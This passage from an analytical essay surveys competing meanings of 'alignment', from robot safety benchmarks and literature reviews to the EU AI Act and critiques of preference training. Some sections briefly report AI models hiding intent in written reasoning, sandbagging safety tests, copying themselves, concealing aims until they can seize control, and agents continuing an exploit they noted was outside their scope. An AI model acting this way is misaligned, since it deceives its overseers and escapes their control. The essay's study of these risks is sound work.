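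SafeVLA's rules probably wouldn't penalize handing the knife to the child, because they cover a knife that might fall off an edge but not one handed to a person. Fan and colleagues would miss it too, because their simulated scenes contain no people. *LIBERO-Safety* comes closer, with tasks in which the robot interacts with simulated people and others in which a model should refuse malicious instructions, foresee physical hazards and notice subtler traps. But "Hand over the knife" isn't a malicious instruction, so these tests would catch the failure only if one of them used that instruction with a child as the recipient.

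If the child made the request, the robot might count as aligned. A CIRL game has one human, and its rules don't specify who that should be. If the robot's designers let it treat whoever is speaking as the human, then it shares the reward of the child, who wants the knife, and the game leaves out the parent in the next room.

### Do the senses merge in a robot?

One could object that these distinctions no longer hold once a system has a body, because a geometric error can itself cause harm. A badly calibrated camera could make the robot's fingers close 2 centimetres to one side of the knife and injure someone whose thumb is there.

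Safety researchers measure danger in geometric and physical units. For the simple car, Tayal and Nambi can calculate a true safety margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the car should keep. Fan and colleagues' limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object, and 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. Fifteen of the models they tested completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of attempts. *SafeStage* (2026) calls such a result an "unsafe success". One of its examples is a robot that puts a hammer into a bin with a fragile object inside. Whether that is safe depends partly on the hammer's path and on how much room it leaves.

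One event can be a failure in both senses without the two senses being the same. A 2-centimetre error with a sponge is harmless, and the child can be hurt even when the error is zero. The limits also depend on what people want. Fan and colleagues don't apply the tilt limit when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack, because the task requires tilting the bottle.

The repairs also differ. Recalibrating the camera would remove the 2-centimetre error, but it would also make the robot more reliable at giving knives to children. Safety training might teach the robot to keep its fingers 5 centimetres away from people's hands, which would make the error harmless in most cases without correcting the camera's calibration.

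How far the meanings of "alignment" overlap also depends on the definition of value alignment. Arbital's definition includes good outcomes, so a calibration error that makes a robot injure someone while handing over a knife could count as an alignment failure. Under Christiano's definition it doesn't, because the robot was trying to hand over the knife safely. Under either definition, an engineer still has to find the fault. SafeVLA's total doesn't identify it, because hitting a vase counts the same whether the robot misjudged the distance, forgot the vase was there or had never learned to avoid it.

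## What reviews, a law and a position paper show about the confusion

The word "alignment" can confuse people from different fields as well as people within AI safety. Someone who looks for work on making chatbots behave well and finds a paper on ship navigation will notice the mistake when they read the abstract. But two safety researchers who agree that a chatbot should be "aligned" may not notice for a long time that they mean different things by it, because they are talking about the same chatbot.

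### What a literature search had to leave out

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed research on value alignment published up to November 2023. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "value align*" and "alignment problem*" (the asterisk stands for any ending) together with words such as "AI", "agent" or "autonomous". They knew from an earlier review that the search would also return papers from other fields, so they excluded anything that mentioned time series, knowledge graphs, "SINS", protein sequences or genomes.

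Most of these topics have correspondence problems of their own. Biologists align two genomes by lining up two long strings of letters so that similar stretches sit opposite each other. A program aligns two knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, by finding the entries that stand for the same thing in both.

McKinlay and colleagues don't spell out "SINS", but it almost certainly means a strapdown inertial navigation system, which has to find north before a vehicle sets off. *Optimization-Based Velocity-Integral Sliding-Window Coarse Alignment* (2026) uses the abbreviation this way and calls finding the unit's starting orientation "alignment". In *Semi-Analytic Method for SINS Attitude and Parameters Online Estimation* (2018), the author thanks two colleagues for discussing "the SINS initial alignment problem". An abstract that used this phrase about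 an autonomous submarine would match both halves of the search even if it never mentioned values.

Excluding every paper that contains a certain word can remove relevant papers. McKinlay and colleagues kept the same exclusions when they searched for work on virtue ethics. If Scopus ignores capital letters, as most search engines do, they would have lost any paper on virtue ethics that mentioned sins. They would also have lost a paper about storing people's values in a knowledge graph. Nobody knows how many relevant papers they lost this way.

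McKinlay and colleagues removed other papers after reading them. In research on human-robot interaction, "alignment" often meant only that a person and a robot coordinate their movements, as they must when they carry a table together. They excluded papers that used the word this way, and papers in which "value" meant a measurement or the output of a function.

They report that three searches returned 734 papers, although their figures for the separate searches add up to 726. Screening left 128. They added 44 from bibliographies and analysed 85 of the resulting 172 in full. In the main search, 373 of 535 papers (70 percent) failed the check of titles and abstracts. That share doesn't measure confusion over "alignment", because the search also included the term "human preference*" and papers could fail over the meaning of "value".

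The shared word therefore caused the reviewers real but small problems. They needed some extra search terms and reading, and they may have missed a few relevant papers.

### Definitions that differ or are missing

When papers did concern human values, McKinlay and colleagues found their definitions "diverse and often shallow", where there were any. Some researchers treat value alignment as coordinating objective functions, the formulas that people and machines try to maximise. McKinlay and colleagues think this view probably comes from the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Others define it as agreement between values and norms, a group's rules of behaviour. Still others state a broad goal that gives developers no direction.

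McKinlay and colleagues name three papers with no definition. They argue that such gaps make it hard to see how papers relate to one another or to judge the state of the field.

Their review can't show how common the gaps are, because it included only papers that defined value alignment at least loosely, though proposing a method for achieving it could count as a definition. One person also sorted all the passages into themes, and no second reader checked the sorting.

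They add another definition to the field, describing value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in different situations, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Under this definition, people and machines have to keep working at alignment, so a developer could never declare it finished. This allows for changes in people's values, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether a model is ready for release.

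### What word counts can't separate

On Language Log, Mark Liberman counted hits for "alignment" and, to check whether the research literature itself had grown, hits for "results". For every 100 hits for "results", there were about 10 for "alignment" in 1970–1974, 161 in 2010–2014 and 54 in 2020–2024. By this measure, the word's relative frequency fell by two-thirds in the years when "AI alignment" became a common phrase, so the counts don't seem to show when AI researchers took over the word.

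The peak is hard to believe. Most scientific papers report results, and far fewer can have reason to mention alignment, so a ratio of 161 to 100 suggests that the search engine's estimates are unreliable. Even exact counts would combine the different senses of the word, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another. To separate them, someone would have to read a random sample of papers from each period and note how each one uses the word.

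### Six problems with one name

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, argues that the trouble within AI safety comes from the idea that there is one alignment problem. Peli Grietzer wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a small organisation concerned with AI's effect on human autonomy, and drew on internal notes by Tushita Jha, who later co-wrote *Position*. It lists six problems, each of which at least some people call "the alignment problem":

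1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that have developed aims of their own
2. making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people
3. getting AI systems to solve problems as users or designers specify them
4. making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to run their own lives
5. teaching advanced AI agents a human utility function, which is a formula for how much people value each possible outcome
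6. making sure that AI leads to good results for society in the long run

A reader asked how preventing a takeover differs from protecting people's ability to run their own lives. The answer described a benevolent AI that keeps everyone happy and makes every decision for them. Some people might accept such an AI to avoid a hostile takeover, but nobody would be in charge of their own life.

Grietzer claims that the shared name causes widespread miscommunication. Many mainstream AI researchers count work on problem 3 as alignment research, while people who fear a takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement under a safety label. If the two groups argue about who may use the word, they never reach the useful question of whether more reliable systems make a takeover less likely.

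The word can also hide a theory. Grietzer describes a view, developed at a research group in Berkeley, on which an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or is motivated to take over. Someone who believes this can reasonably use one name for problems 1, 5 and 6, because solving problem 5 would solve the other two. A listener who doesn't share the belief hears three separate promises. (Whether human values are a sensible target at all is a further dispute.)

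The essay has no survey or count of how often people misunderstand one another, but the comments below it include a small example. One reader denied that people commonly use "alignment" to mean avoiding takeover, while Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on that problem around 2016. The same reader objected most to using "alignment" for reliable tools. The reader argued that a language model has no goals, so it can't be aligned with its user any more than an axe can be aligned with a woodcutter.

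Another reader defended the broad label by comparing it with "ethics", which covers both designing a system for allocating donated organs and arguing about whether moral claims can be true, but is still narrower than "philosophy". Someone replied that the whole family of problems deserves a name, but that people were misunderstanding one another. They cited a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, where "alignment" mostly meant that systems do their tasks reliably.

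The comparison with ethics works for "alignment" as the name of a field, but not for the adjective "aligned". A person who studies ethics doesn't thereby claim to be ethical, but a company that calls its model "aligned" does claim a result. "Alignment" is informative enough as a department's name, but testers have to state in their report which problem they examined.

### Three ideals that may compete

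Jha and colleagues reduce the uses of "AI alignment" to three ideals, which differ in what people want to align and what they want to align it with. The examples of failure in the last column are simplified.

| Ideal | What people want to align | To what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on a task | The developers' intentions | A chatbot gets a sum wrong |
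| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, with the people and institutions around them | An outside standard of what is good for society | A video service recommends ever angrier videos because people click on them |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very capable future system is optimising for | Aims that don't lead it to seize control | A system conceals its aim until nobody can stop it |

If its designers wanted clicks, the video service would be a success by the standard of task reliability. This is the easy case, in which people disagree about the target. Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that getting closer to one ideal can take a system further from another.

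They argue that a takeover requires a highly competent system, while many social harms come from incompetent ones, such as a crime-prediction program that has learned shallow associations from biased police records. Making systems more competent could therefore reduce these social harms but raise the risk of a takeover.

Their main example is hallucination in language models. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce it, but those who worry about takeover may object, because a model with more accurate knowledge is a more capable opponent, unless developers add specific countermeasures.

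Whether the example works depends on how developers reduce the false statements. Suppose two teams try to improve a chatbot that answers 100 questions. One trains it to decline to answer when it is unsure, and the other connects it to a search engine.

| | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Trained to decline when unsure | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Connected to a search engine | 85 | 5 | 10 |

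Both teams cut false answers from 30 to 5, so a test that counts only false answers gives them the same score. But only the search engine lets the chatbot answer more questions correctly. The objection about competence is therefore much stronger against the search engine than against the training, although a model that can detect its own likely errors has also gained some competence.

Fewer false statements from models could even help prevent an AI takeover. People who supervise AI agents rely partly on the agents' reports of what they have done, and an agent that invents its reports is harder to supervise.

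Another of Jha and colleagues' examples weakens the argument. They point out that a model can improve at mathematics while hallucinating more, and cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test. If competence and hallucination can rise together, reducing hallucination need not make a model more dangerous.

A better example in their paper concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI researchers warned in 2025 that training a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of this text can teach it to hide its intent while still misbehaving. The text then looks better to users, but people watching for an AI takeover lose a warning sign. A single training step produces both effects, whereas the hallucination example depends on the method.

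Aims can also conflict *within* one ideal. Jha and colleagues mention face-recognition programs that researchers found to be racially biased, including one from IBM, which had tested face recognition with the New York police. More varied training photographs would reduce the errors, but they would also make the software more useful to the police, which would not reassure someone worried about surveillance. Bias and surveillance both fall under social judiciousness, so replacing "alignment" with that more precise term would still leave a reader unsure which problem a developer had fixed.

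Because "alignment" has several meanings, a developer can report better "alignment" without mentioning that alignment in another sense got worse. The evidence above doesn't show that the shared word causes the conflicts. Goals can conflict without sharing a name, as when a heavier car door protects passengers but makes the car burn more fuel.

### Three objections

Jha and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that a single concept of alignment could cover all three ideals. They reply that the ideals are incompatible, like "red all over" and "green all over", and not merely different, like "red" and "square". They say no single ideal can unite them if a measure helps one and harms another.

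This reply is too quick, because parts of one goal often compete. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure but damage the kidneys, and both effects matter to the patient's health. Jha and colleagues are more convincing when they deny that the disputes are only about values. Hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority mostly think it is unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

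Another objection is that conflicts between the ideals exist but are rare in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data or having outsiders test a model, serves several ideals at once. But they add that outside testers might look for demographic bias when the worry was that the model could copy itself to other computers. They ask anyone who thinks the ideals mostly agree to argue for that view. The request is fair, but it applies equally to them, because their examples show that conflicts can happen, not that they are common.

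The remaining objection is that the paper contains no data. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure anything. For future work, they ask how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities that a scheming model could use, and whether a model that understands its own situation better also gets better at deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

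Both questions look answerable. A researcher could take one model, reduce its hallucinations in several ways, and run the same tests for scheming before and after each change. Until somebody does this, the size of the trade-off and its direction for any particular method remain unknown.

### Who writes papers with whom

Jha and colleagues do cite one quantitative study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which looked at who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics here means research on present harms such as biased decisions, and on who should answer for them. Jha and colleagues say the study found a high degree of "citation homophily", meaning that researchers mostly cite their own side, but it didn't measure citations. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider it a more direct sign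 of collaboration than citations, and they say it doesn't capture whether the two sides read each other.

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It included only those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

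Roytburg and Miller labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers in the collection. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors with the same label. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors.

These percentages probably overstate the separation, because writing a paper together changes the authors' labels. Suppose someone who has written only about jailbreaks (tricks that make a model break its rules) writes a paper with someone who has written only about fairness. If the paper contains only safety keywords, the fairness researcher becomes a mixed author, and if it contains both safety and ethics keywords, both researchers do. A link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore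 never appear. The overall figure is also higher than the figure for either group, which suggests that it counts links between mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the network, as links within a group.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of these chains, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people have many co-authors, whatever their subject, rather than because they link the two fields in particular.

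The distance between the groups is a little more informative. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The labeling method could explain part of this difference too, since it tends to give co-authors similar labels.

The small share of mixed papers is the clearest evidence that the two groups are separate, but it doesn't show that the word "alignment" is to blame. Roytburg and Miller describe the barriers as more social and institutional than intellectual. The two groups also have real disagreements. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and some engineers find calls for justice too vague to turn into code. The two groups might seldom write together even if they didn't both use the word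 "alignment".

The proposed remedies conflict. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks, mixed review panels, and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Jha and colleagues cautiously recommend separate tracks and separate reviewers, so that experts judge work in their own area, and call the plans for unification premature. Figures on past co-authorship can't show which approach would produce better research.

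### What the EU AI Act means by alignment

Policymakers use the word as well. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions alignment in two quite different ways.

Recital 110, reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here is a relation that may fail, and the lawmakers worry that people could then lose control of a system. The phrase leaves unclear whose intent matters, but the recital lists deliberate misuse separately, so the drafters evidently didn't think a model that obeys a malicious user is safe.

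In Annex XI, alignment is a procedure. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" among the things a developer must document. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, and "alignment" is most naturally read as covering methods such as preference training. The requirement applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (European Union, 2024).

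Suppose a developer writes in its file that it aligned its model by training it on 30,000 human rankings. An auditor could infer that the training took place and, if the description is as detailed as the annex requires, check who did the ranking and what instructions they followed. The auditor could not infer that the model does what people intend, and would have even less reason to conclude that it treats groups fairly or would allow itself to be switched off.

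The same section also calls for evaluation results, with the criteria, the metrics and the limitations of the methods. An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves should start with those results. They show this only if the developer ran a suitable test, so the auditor still has to decide which kind of failure to look for.

The two passages also differ in legal force. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a web page about later amendments to the Act, explains that recitals don't bind on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The annex, by contrast, sets out documentation duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and, among other changes, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The passages quoted above use the 2024 wording.

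Jha and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't distinguish between their ideals when it discusses audits. Policymakers who require an alignment audit therefore have no clear basis for choosing between, say, a test for demographic bias and a test of whether a model can copy itself. This is a fair criticism of how the Act uses the word "alignment", but the surrounding text is clearer, because Recital 110 names false and discriminatory content, reliability and fairness without calling any of them alignment.

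The guidance on how to comply separates them further. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The Commission says that the Code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, reports that an appendix lists model tendencies that can create systemic risk, with separate entries for misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and discriminatory bias. A company or regulator that follows the Code therefore already has different names for much of what Jha and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish.

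Harm from misreading "alignment" is plausible but undocumented. Jha and colleagues cite no audit that tested the wrong property because somebody misread the word, and neither Grietzer nor McKinlay and colleagues describe an accident, a bad law or a wasted grant that they trace to it. Researchers could look for harm by giving each official one of two versions of a report on a model, one saying that it "underwent alignment" and the other that its developer trained it on the ratings of 40 contractors. They could then ask how likely the model is to discriminate or to resist being switched off. If officials who read "alignment" thought either was less likely, that would be evidence that the word misleads decision-makers.

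## Objections to how the alignment field frames its problem

A clearer word would help the officials in that experiment, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who think the field is working on the wrong problem. Some object to the word itself, and others to the target that AI systems are supposed to match, the habit of examining one model at a time, or the research as a whole. Some of these objections depend more than others on what the word suggests, which is that someone adjusts one thing until it fits a fixed standard.

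### An undefined target

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, call "alignment" an *empty signifier*. This term from political theory means a word with no fixed meaning, which many groups can support because each fills it in differently. "Change" on an election poster works this way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can train a model to be aligned without deciding which behaviour counts as aligned.
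2. Researchers share no definition that would settle this. Some want to align AI with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences or expectations, and others equate alignment with avoiding harm.
3. Somebody therefore settles it while collecting the training data, by choosing what the raters judge and who the raters are.
4. Anyone who then calls the model aligned with "human values" hides that choice and presents a few people's views as everyone's.

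To support the third step, Kirk and colleagues sorted existing projects by whether raters judge a broad quality or named traits, and by who defines the terms.

| | The developer defines the terms | The raters interpret the terms |
|---|---|---|
| A broad quality | OpenAI asked which summary was best and explained in detail what makes a summary good | A chatbot comparison site asked internet users which of two answers was better |
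| Named traits | Google asked about safety and defined it according to the company's own AI principles | Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers and mostly let raters decide what that meant |

Researchers in one project tried to measure alignment by asking raters how far a text was "aligned with" a human value such as morality, so the raters had to decide for themselves what "aligned" meant.

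Kirk and colleagues point out that when the terms are left open, a small, unrepresentative group often decides what they mean, and its influence is harder to notice. Leaving them open may therefore look more democratic than it is. They don't recommend any one cell of the table, and they praise the InstructGPT paper for explaining whose preferences shaped the model. They object to an unexplained word and missing documentation, and the research can continue once developers explain the word and supply the documentation.

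LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to the usual description of alignment as making AI act in accordance with human intentions or values. This description leaves open whose values count and by what standard. He recasts the problem using an idea from economics, in which a *principal*, such as a homeowner, gives a job to an *agent*, such as a builder. The job can go badly because the builder wants something else, or because the homeowner can't see what the builder is doing. In LaCroix's version, the agent is an AI system, and the principals include the people who build it, sell it, use it or live with its effects.

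Misalignment can then arise along three axes. LaCroix illustrates them with predictive policing, in which software tells the police where to expect crime:

- The objectives axis concerns how well the program's formula captures the goal. The police want less crime, but the program learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police have been.
- The information axis concerns what people can observe and check. The residents of a heavily patrolled district can't inspect the program or see how it uses the records.
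- The principals axis concerns whose interests count. The people most affected by the patrols have the least power to correct the program.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and six of the city's ten patrols start in the first. If each patrol makes five arrests a month, police will record 30 arrests in the first district and 20 in the second. If a program then moves one patrol a month to the district with more arrests, all ten will be in the first district after four months, and police will record no more arrests in the second.

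Progress on one axis doesn't necessarily bring progress on the others. A survey of crime victims would measure crime better than arrests do, but residents would still have no say in how the police used the results. LaCroix concludes that a system is always aligned with particular people and to some degree, so institutions have to keep managing the problem. He expects this to get harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its target was narrow and few people had a direct stake in it.

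LaCroix's account fits some problems less well. It places a network's learning a goal other than the one its training rewarded on the information axis, but engineers who could see the wrong goal clearly would still have to change it. LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure misalignment with complex goals, even in principle, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to design a better formula. This argument overlooks measures that are good enough for checking a program but too expensive for training it. For example, a police force could survey victims once a year and compare the results with the program's daily predictions.

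LaCroix's objection concerns the target of alignment. Thinking of alignment as matching a fixed standard contributes to the error he describes. A wheel has one specification, so someone who thinks of wheels may look for one set of "human values" that AI should match. But this doesn't explain why people leave the target out altogether. Registering a laser scan requires a second scan, so anyone who took the geometry seriously would immediately ask what AI should be aligned to.

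### Choosing principles fairly

Gabriel (2020) had already replied to this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values. He favours principles that combine several of these. Because people reasonably disagree about morality, he asks how they could fairly choose principles for AI rather than which moral theory is true. On this view, people can define a target even while they disagree.

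One method starts from principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. Protection from violence has wide support but gives an AI system little guidance about what to do. A right to health care gives more, but fewer people support it.

Another method is to consider what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might want it to remain under human control. They might even insist that it benefit the worst off.

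The remaining method combines people's actual views, by voting or calculation. Suppose three people rank a chatbot's possible responses to a question about a risky diet.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer |
| Chloe | Refuse | Answer | Answer with a warning |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer a plain answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever response the developer chooses, a majority prefers another. Gabriel notes that economists have proved many results of this kind. Any rule that turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate some condition that looks quite mild.

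In response to later versions of this proposal, LaCroix points out that a fair procedure addresses only the principals axis. People could agree on how to choose the police program's goal and still get a poor formula that nobody outside the company can inspect. This is true, but Gabriel meant his proposal to solve the problem of choosing values, and an imperfect procedure may still be much better than none.

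The reply shows that developers *could* define their target legitimately, but not whether they have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) endorses principles that come from fair public deliberation, but adds that developers' early design choices are also key. The models people use today already reflect such choices, so Kirk and colleagues' request for documentation still applies.

### Preferences as a measure of value

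Other critics accept that developers have chosen a target and think it is the wrong one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach "preferentist". Their case against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Preference training represents what a person values with one number for each outcome, called its *utility*, and treats the person's choices as evidence of those numbers.
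2. People's values don't always fit such numbers. People may be unable to rank some options, their preferences change, and what they want depends on the situation.
3. A system could therefore learn the numbers perfectly, maximise them, and still fail to serve what people value.

The usual link between choices and utilities is a formula called *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability of an option proportional to *e* raised to the power βU, where U is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this becomes

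P(first option) = σ(β(U₁ − U₂))

With β = 1, this is the formula in InstructGPT's reward model. If the first option's utility is 1 higher than the second's, the person picks the first option half the time when β is 0 and 99 percent of the time when β is 5.

Suppose someone is torn between nursing and carpentry, and picks each half the time when asked. The formula gives the two jobs equal utility. Any pay rise for carpenters should then make the person favor carpentry, but many people would remain just as torn, because they can't measure caring for patients and making furniture on one scale. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*.

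Researchers also can't use the formula to tell a person who usually picks what they value most from one who perversely picks what they value least, because reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Researchers have to assume that people are roughly rational, but psychologists have found many ways in which people systematically aren't.

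Even perfectly measured preferences can be a bad guide. Gabriel points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, and sometimes want to harm other people or control those people's private lives. People who have been poor for a long time may also have learned to expect little, so a system that gave them only what they asked for would preserve the unfairness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with the norms of its social role, and all stakeholders should help negotiate those norms. For example, a tutoring program would refuse to write a student's essay, even if the student would prefer that it did, because a good tutor would refuse. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the standard of a good assistant. Society would then have many AI systems held to different standards, instead of one system that serves everyone's combined preferences.

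*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to find out how common the preferentist approach is. Of these papers, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 9 percent used principles. About 79 percent neither defined nor described values.

These figures can't be generalized to the whole field. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited at least one of four well-known publications, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample was bound to contain a lot of preference training. The readers also disagreed often. The paper's text gives their average agreement as around 85 percent, but the 15 figures in its table average about 70 percent.

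The best defence of preferences is that developers can use them as evidence of which answers are better without mistaking them for values. People can often compare two answers even when they can't state a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to judge everything on a single scale.

Developers would also need evidence about role norms, which they could collect in much the same way. They could ask raters which of two replies is more like what a good tutor would say, instead of which they would rather receive, and then use the same loss formula. Preference training would then teach an agreed norm. The critics' proposal would still be an important change, because people would have to agree on the norm before the rating began.

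*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes using prohibitions, such as "do not fabricate citations", for safety, accuracy and consistency, and keeping raters' preferences for qualities such as helpfulness and tone. Raters who choose the better of two answers tend to favour answers that agree with the user, so training on their choices teaches models to flatter.

This would limit the damage that a bad proxy can do, but Cheng expects too much of prohibitions. Cheng claims, without new experiments, that prohibitions never conflict and that after enough of them almost any remaining answer is acceptable. But a chatbot that refuses every request breaks none of them. A rule against revealing private information can also conflict with a rule against concealing a danger to someone's life.

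The critique of preferences is more a case for redirecting the research than for rejecting it, and it doesn't dispute the word "alignment". The idea of a fixed standard matters more here than in any of the other objections. A mechanic can't make a car pass inspection by editing the specification, but a video service can change what its users want by choosing what they see. If the service measures its success by user satisfaction, it may do better by changing users' tastes than by serving the tastes they had.

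### The model as the unit

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment isn't well defined, that people can't solve it where they can define it, and that even solving it wouldn't necessarily prevent the harm. He concludes that a developer can't establish AI safety by checking a property of a model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue a similar thesis in their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property". A polite email that asks a customer to open an attached invoice is harmless if a shop sends it and fraud if a thief does. A model could write the same words for both, so inspecting the model wouldn't show which email was dangerous.

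Großmann first objects to inferring misalignment from bad results. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been doing what its users wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, the invention would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on outcomes. People therefore have to set the target in advance, but their values differ, conflict and change, partly because of AI.

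This shows that alignment has many possible targets, not that it has none. Someone can state one target precisely and test for it, as Großmann accepts for narrow tasks. He also finds choosing principles by a fair process more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, though he says the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process.

The second step relies largely on proofs from computer science. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that checking whether a system has a given alignment property on all possible inputs is *undecidable* if the system is powerful enough to run any program. This means that no program can answer correctly for every such system. For simpler networks, the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

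These results concern the worst case. No program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, often because they wrote those programs with the proof in mind. Großmann concedes that restricted systems may be verifiable, so "not solvable" in his argument means that nobody can give a general guarantee. This is a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

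The philosopher Marcus Arvan, whom Smart and colleagues quote, rejects alignment research itself. He calls alignment a "quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy", partly because any finite set of observations of a model fits infinitely many misaligned patterns of behaviour. But the number of patterns that fit doesn't determine how likely they are. The same argument would also undermine predictions about falling stones, since every observation of one fits infinitely many laws of motion, including some on which stones start falling upward tomorrow.

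Großmann has a better argument from scale. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure, since 100 bad recipes matter much less than 100 break-ins. Failures could also spread if AI systems copied themselves or learned from one another.

The third step is the strongest. Suppose 50,000 residents each ask an AI assistant to write a letter of objection to a planning office that can read 500 letters a month. Every assistant does what its user wants, and the office stops functioning. Großmann warns that comments, applications and filings could overwhelm institutions in this way. He also describes a small group of hackers who would give up on unfamiliar software without an assistant's explanations, each of which looks permissible on its own.

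The experimental evidence for this step is thinner. In one study that Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The step also depends on how alignment is defined. The assistants that paralysed the planning office were aligned if the term means only intent alignment, but not if it includes good outcomes, as it does for Arbital.

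Alignment can be necessary for safety even if it isn't sufficient. Großmann quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop until the alignment problem has been solved, and takes it to mean that development could then safely resume. But MIRI could make that demand while believing that safety also requires other things.

The July attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. According to Großmann, METR called it a "misalignment incident" in its investigation, and one agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but carried on, partly because its peers were doing the same. Each agent's alignment mattered, because the agents could have stopped when they recognised this. But their peers' influence mattered too, and a test of one agent alone might have missed it.

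Alignment may not be strictly necessary, because a weak system on an isolated computer could be safe without it. But it is hard to see what would replace it for a capable system that acts with little supervision. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control and wants political and institutional measures to complement it. He objects to the unit that developers examine and to the promise of a permanent solution.

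Thinking of alignment as matching a fixed standard may encourage that promise, because a mechanic who has set a wheel to its specification has finished the job. But in geometric alignment, parts that fit each other may not add up to a good whole. If a robot adds 100 scans to a map and turns each one half a degree too far relative to the one before, every neighbouring pair fits closely, but the last scan is off by 50 degrees.

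### Whose interests the framing serves

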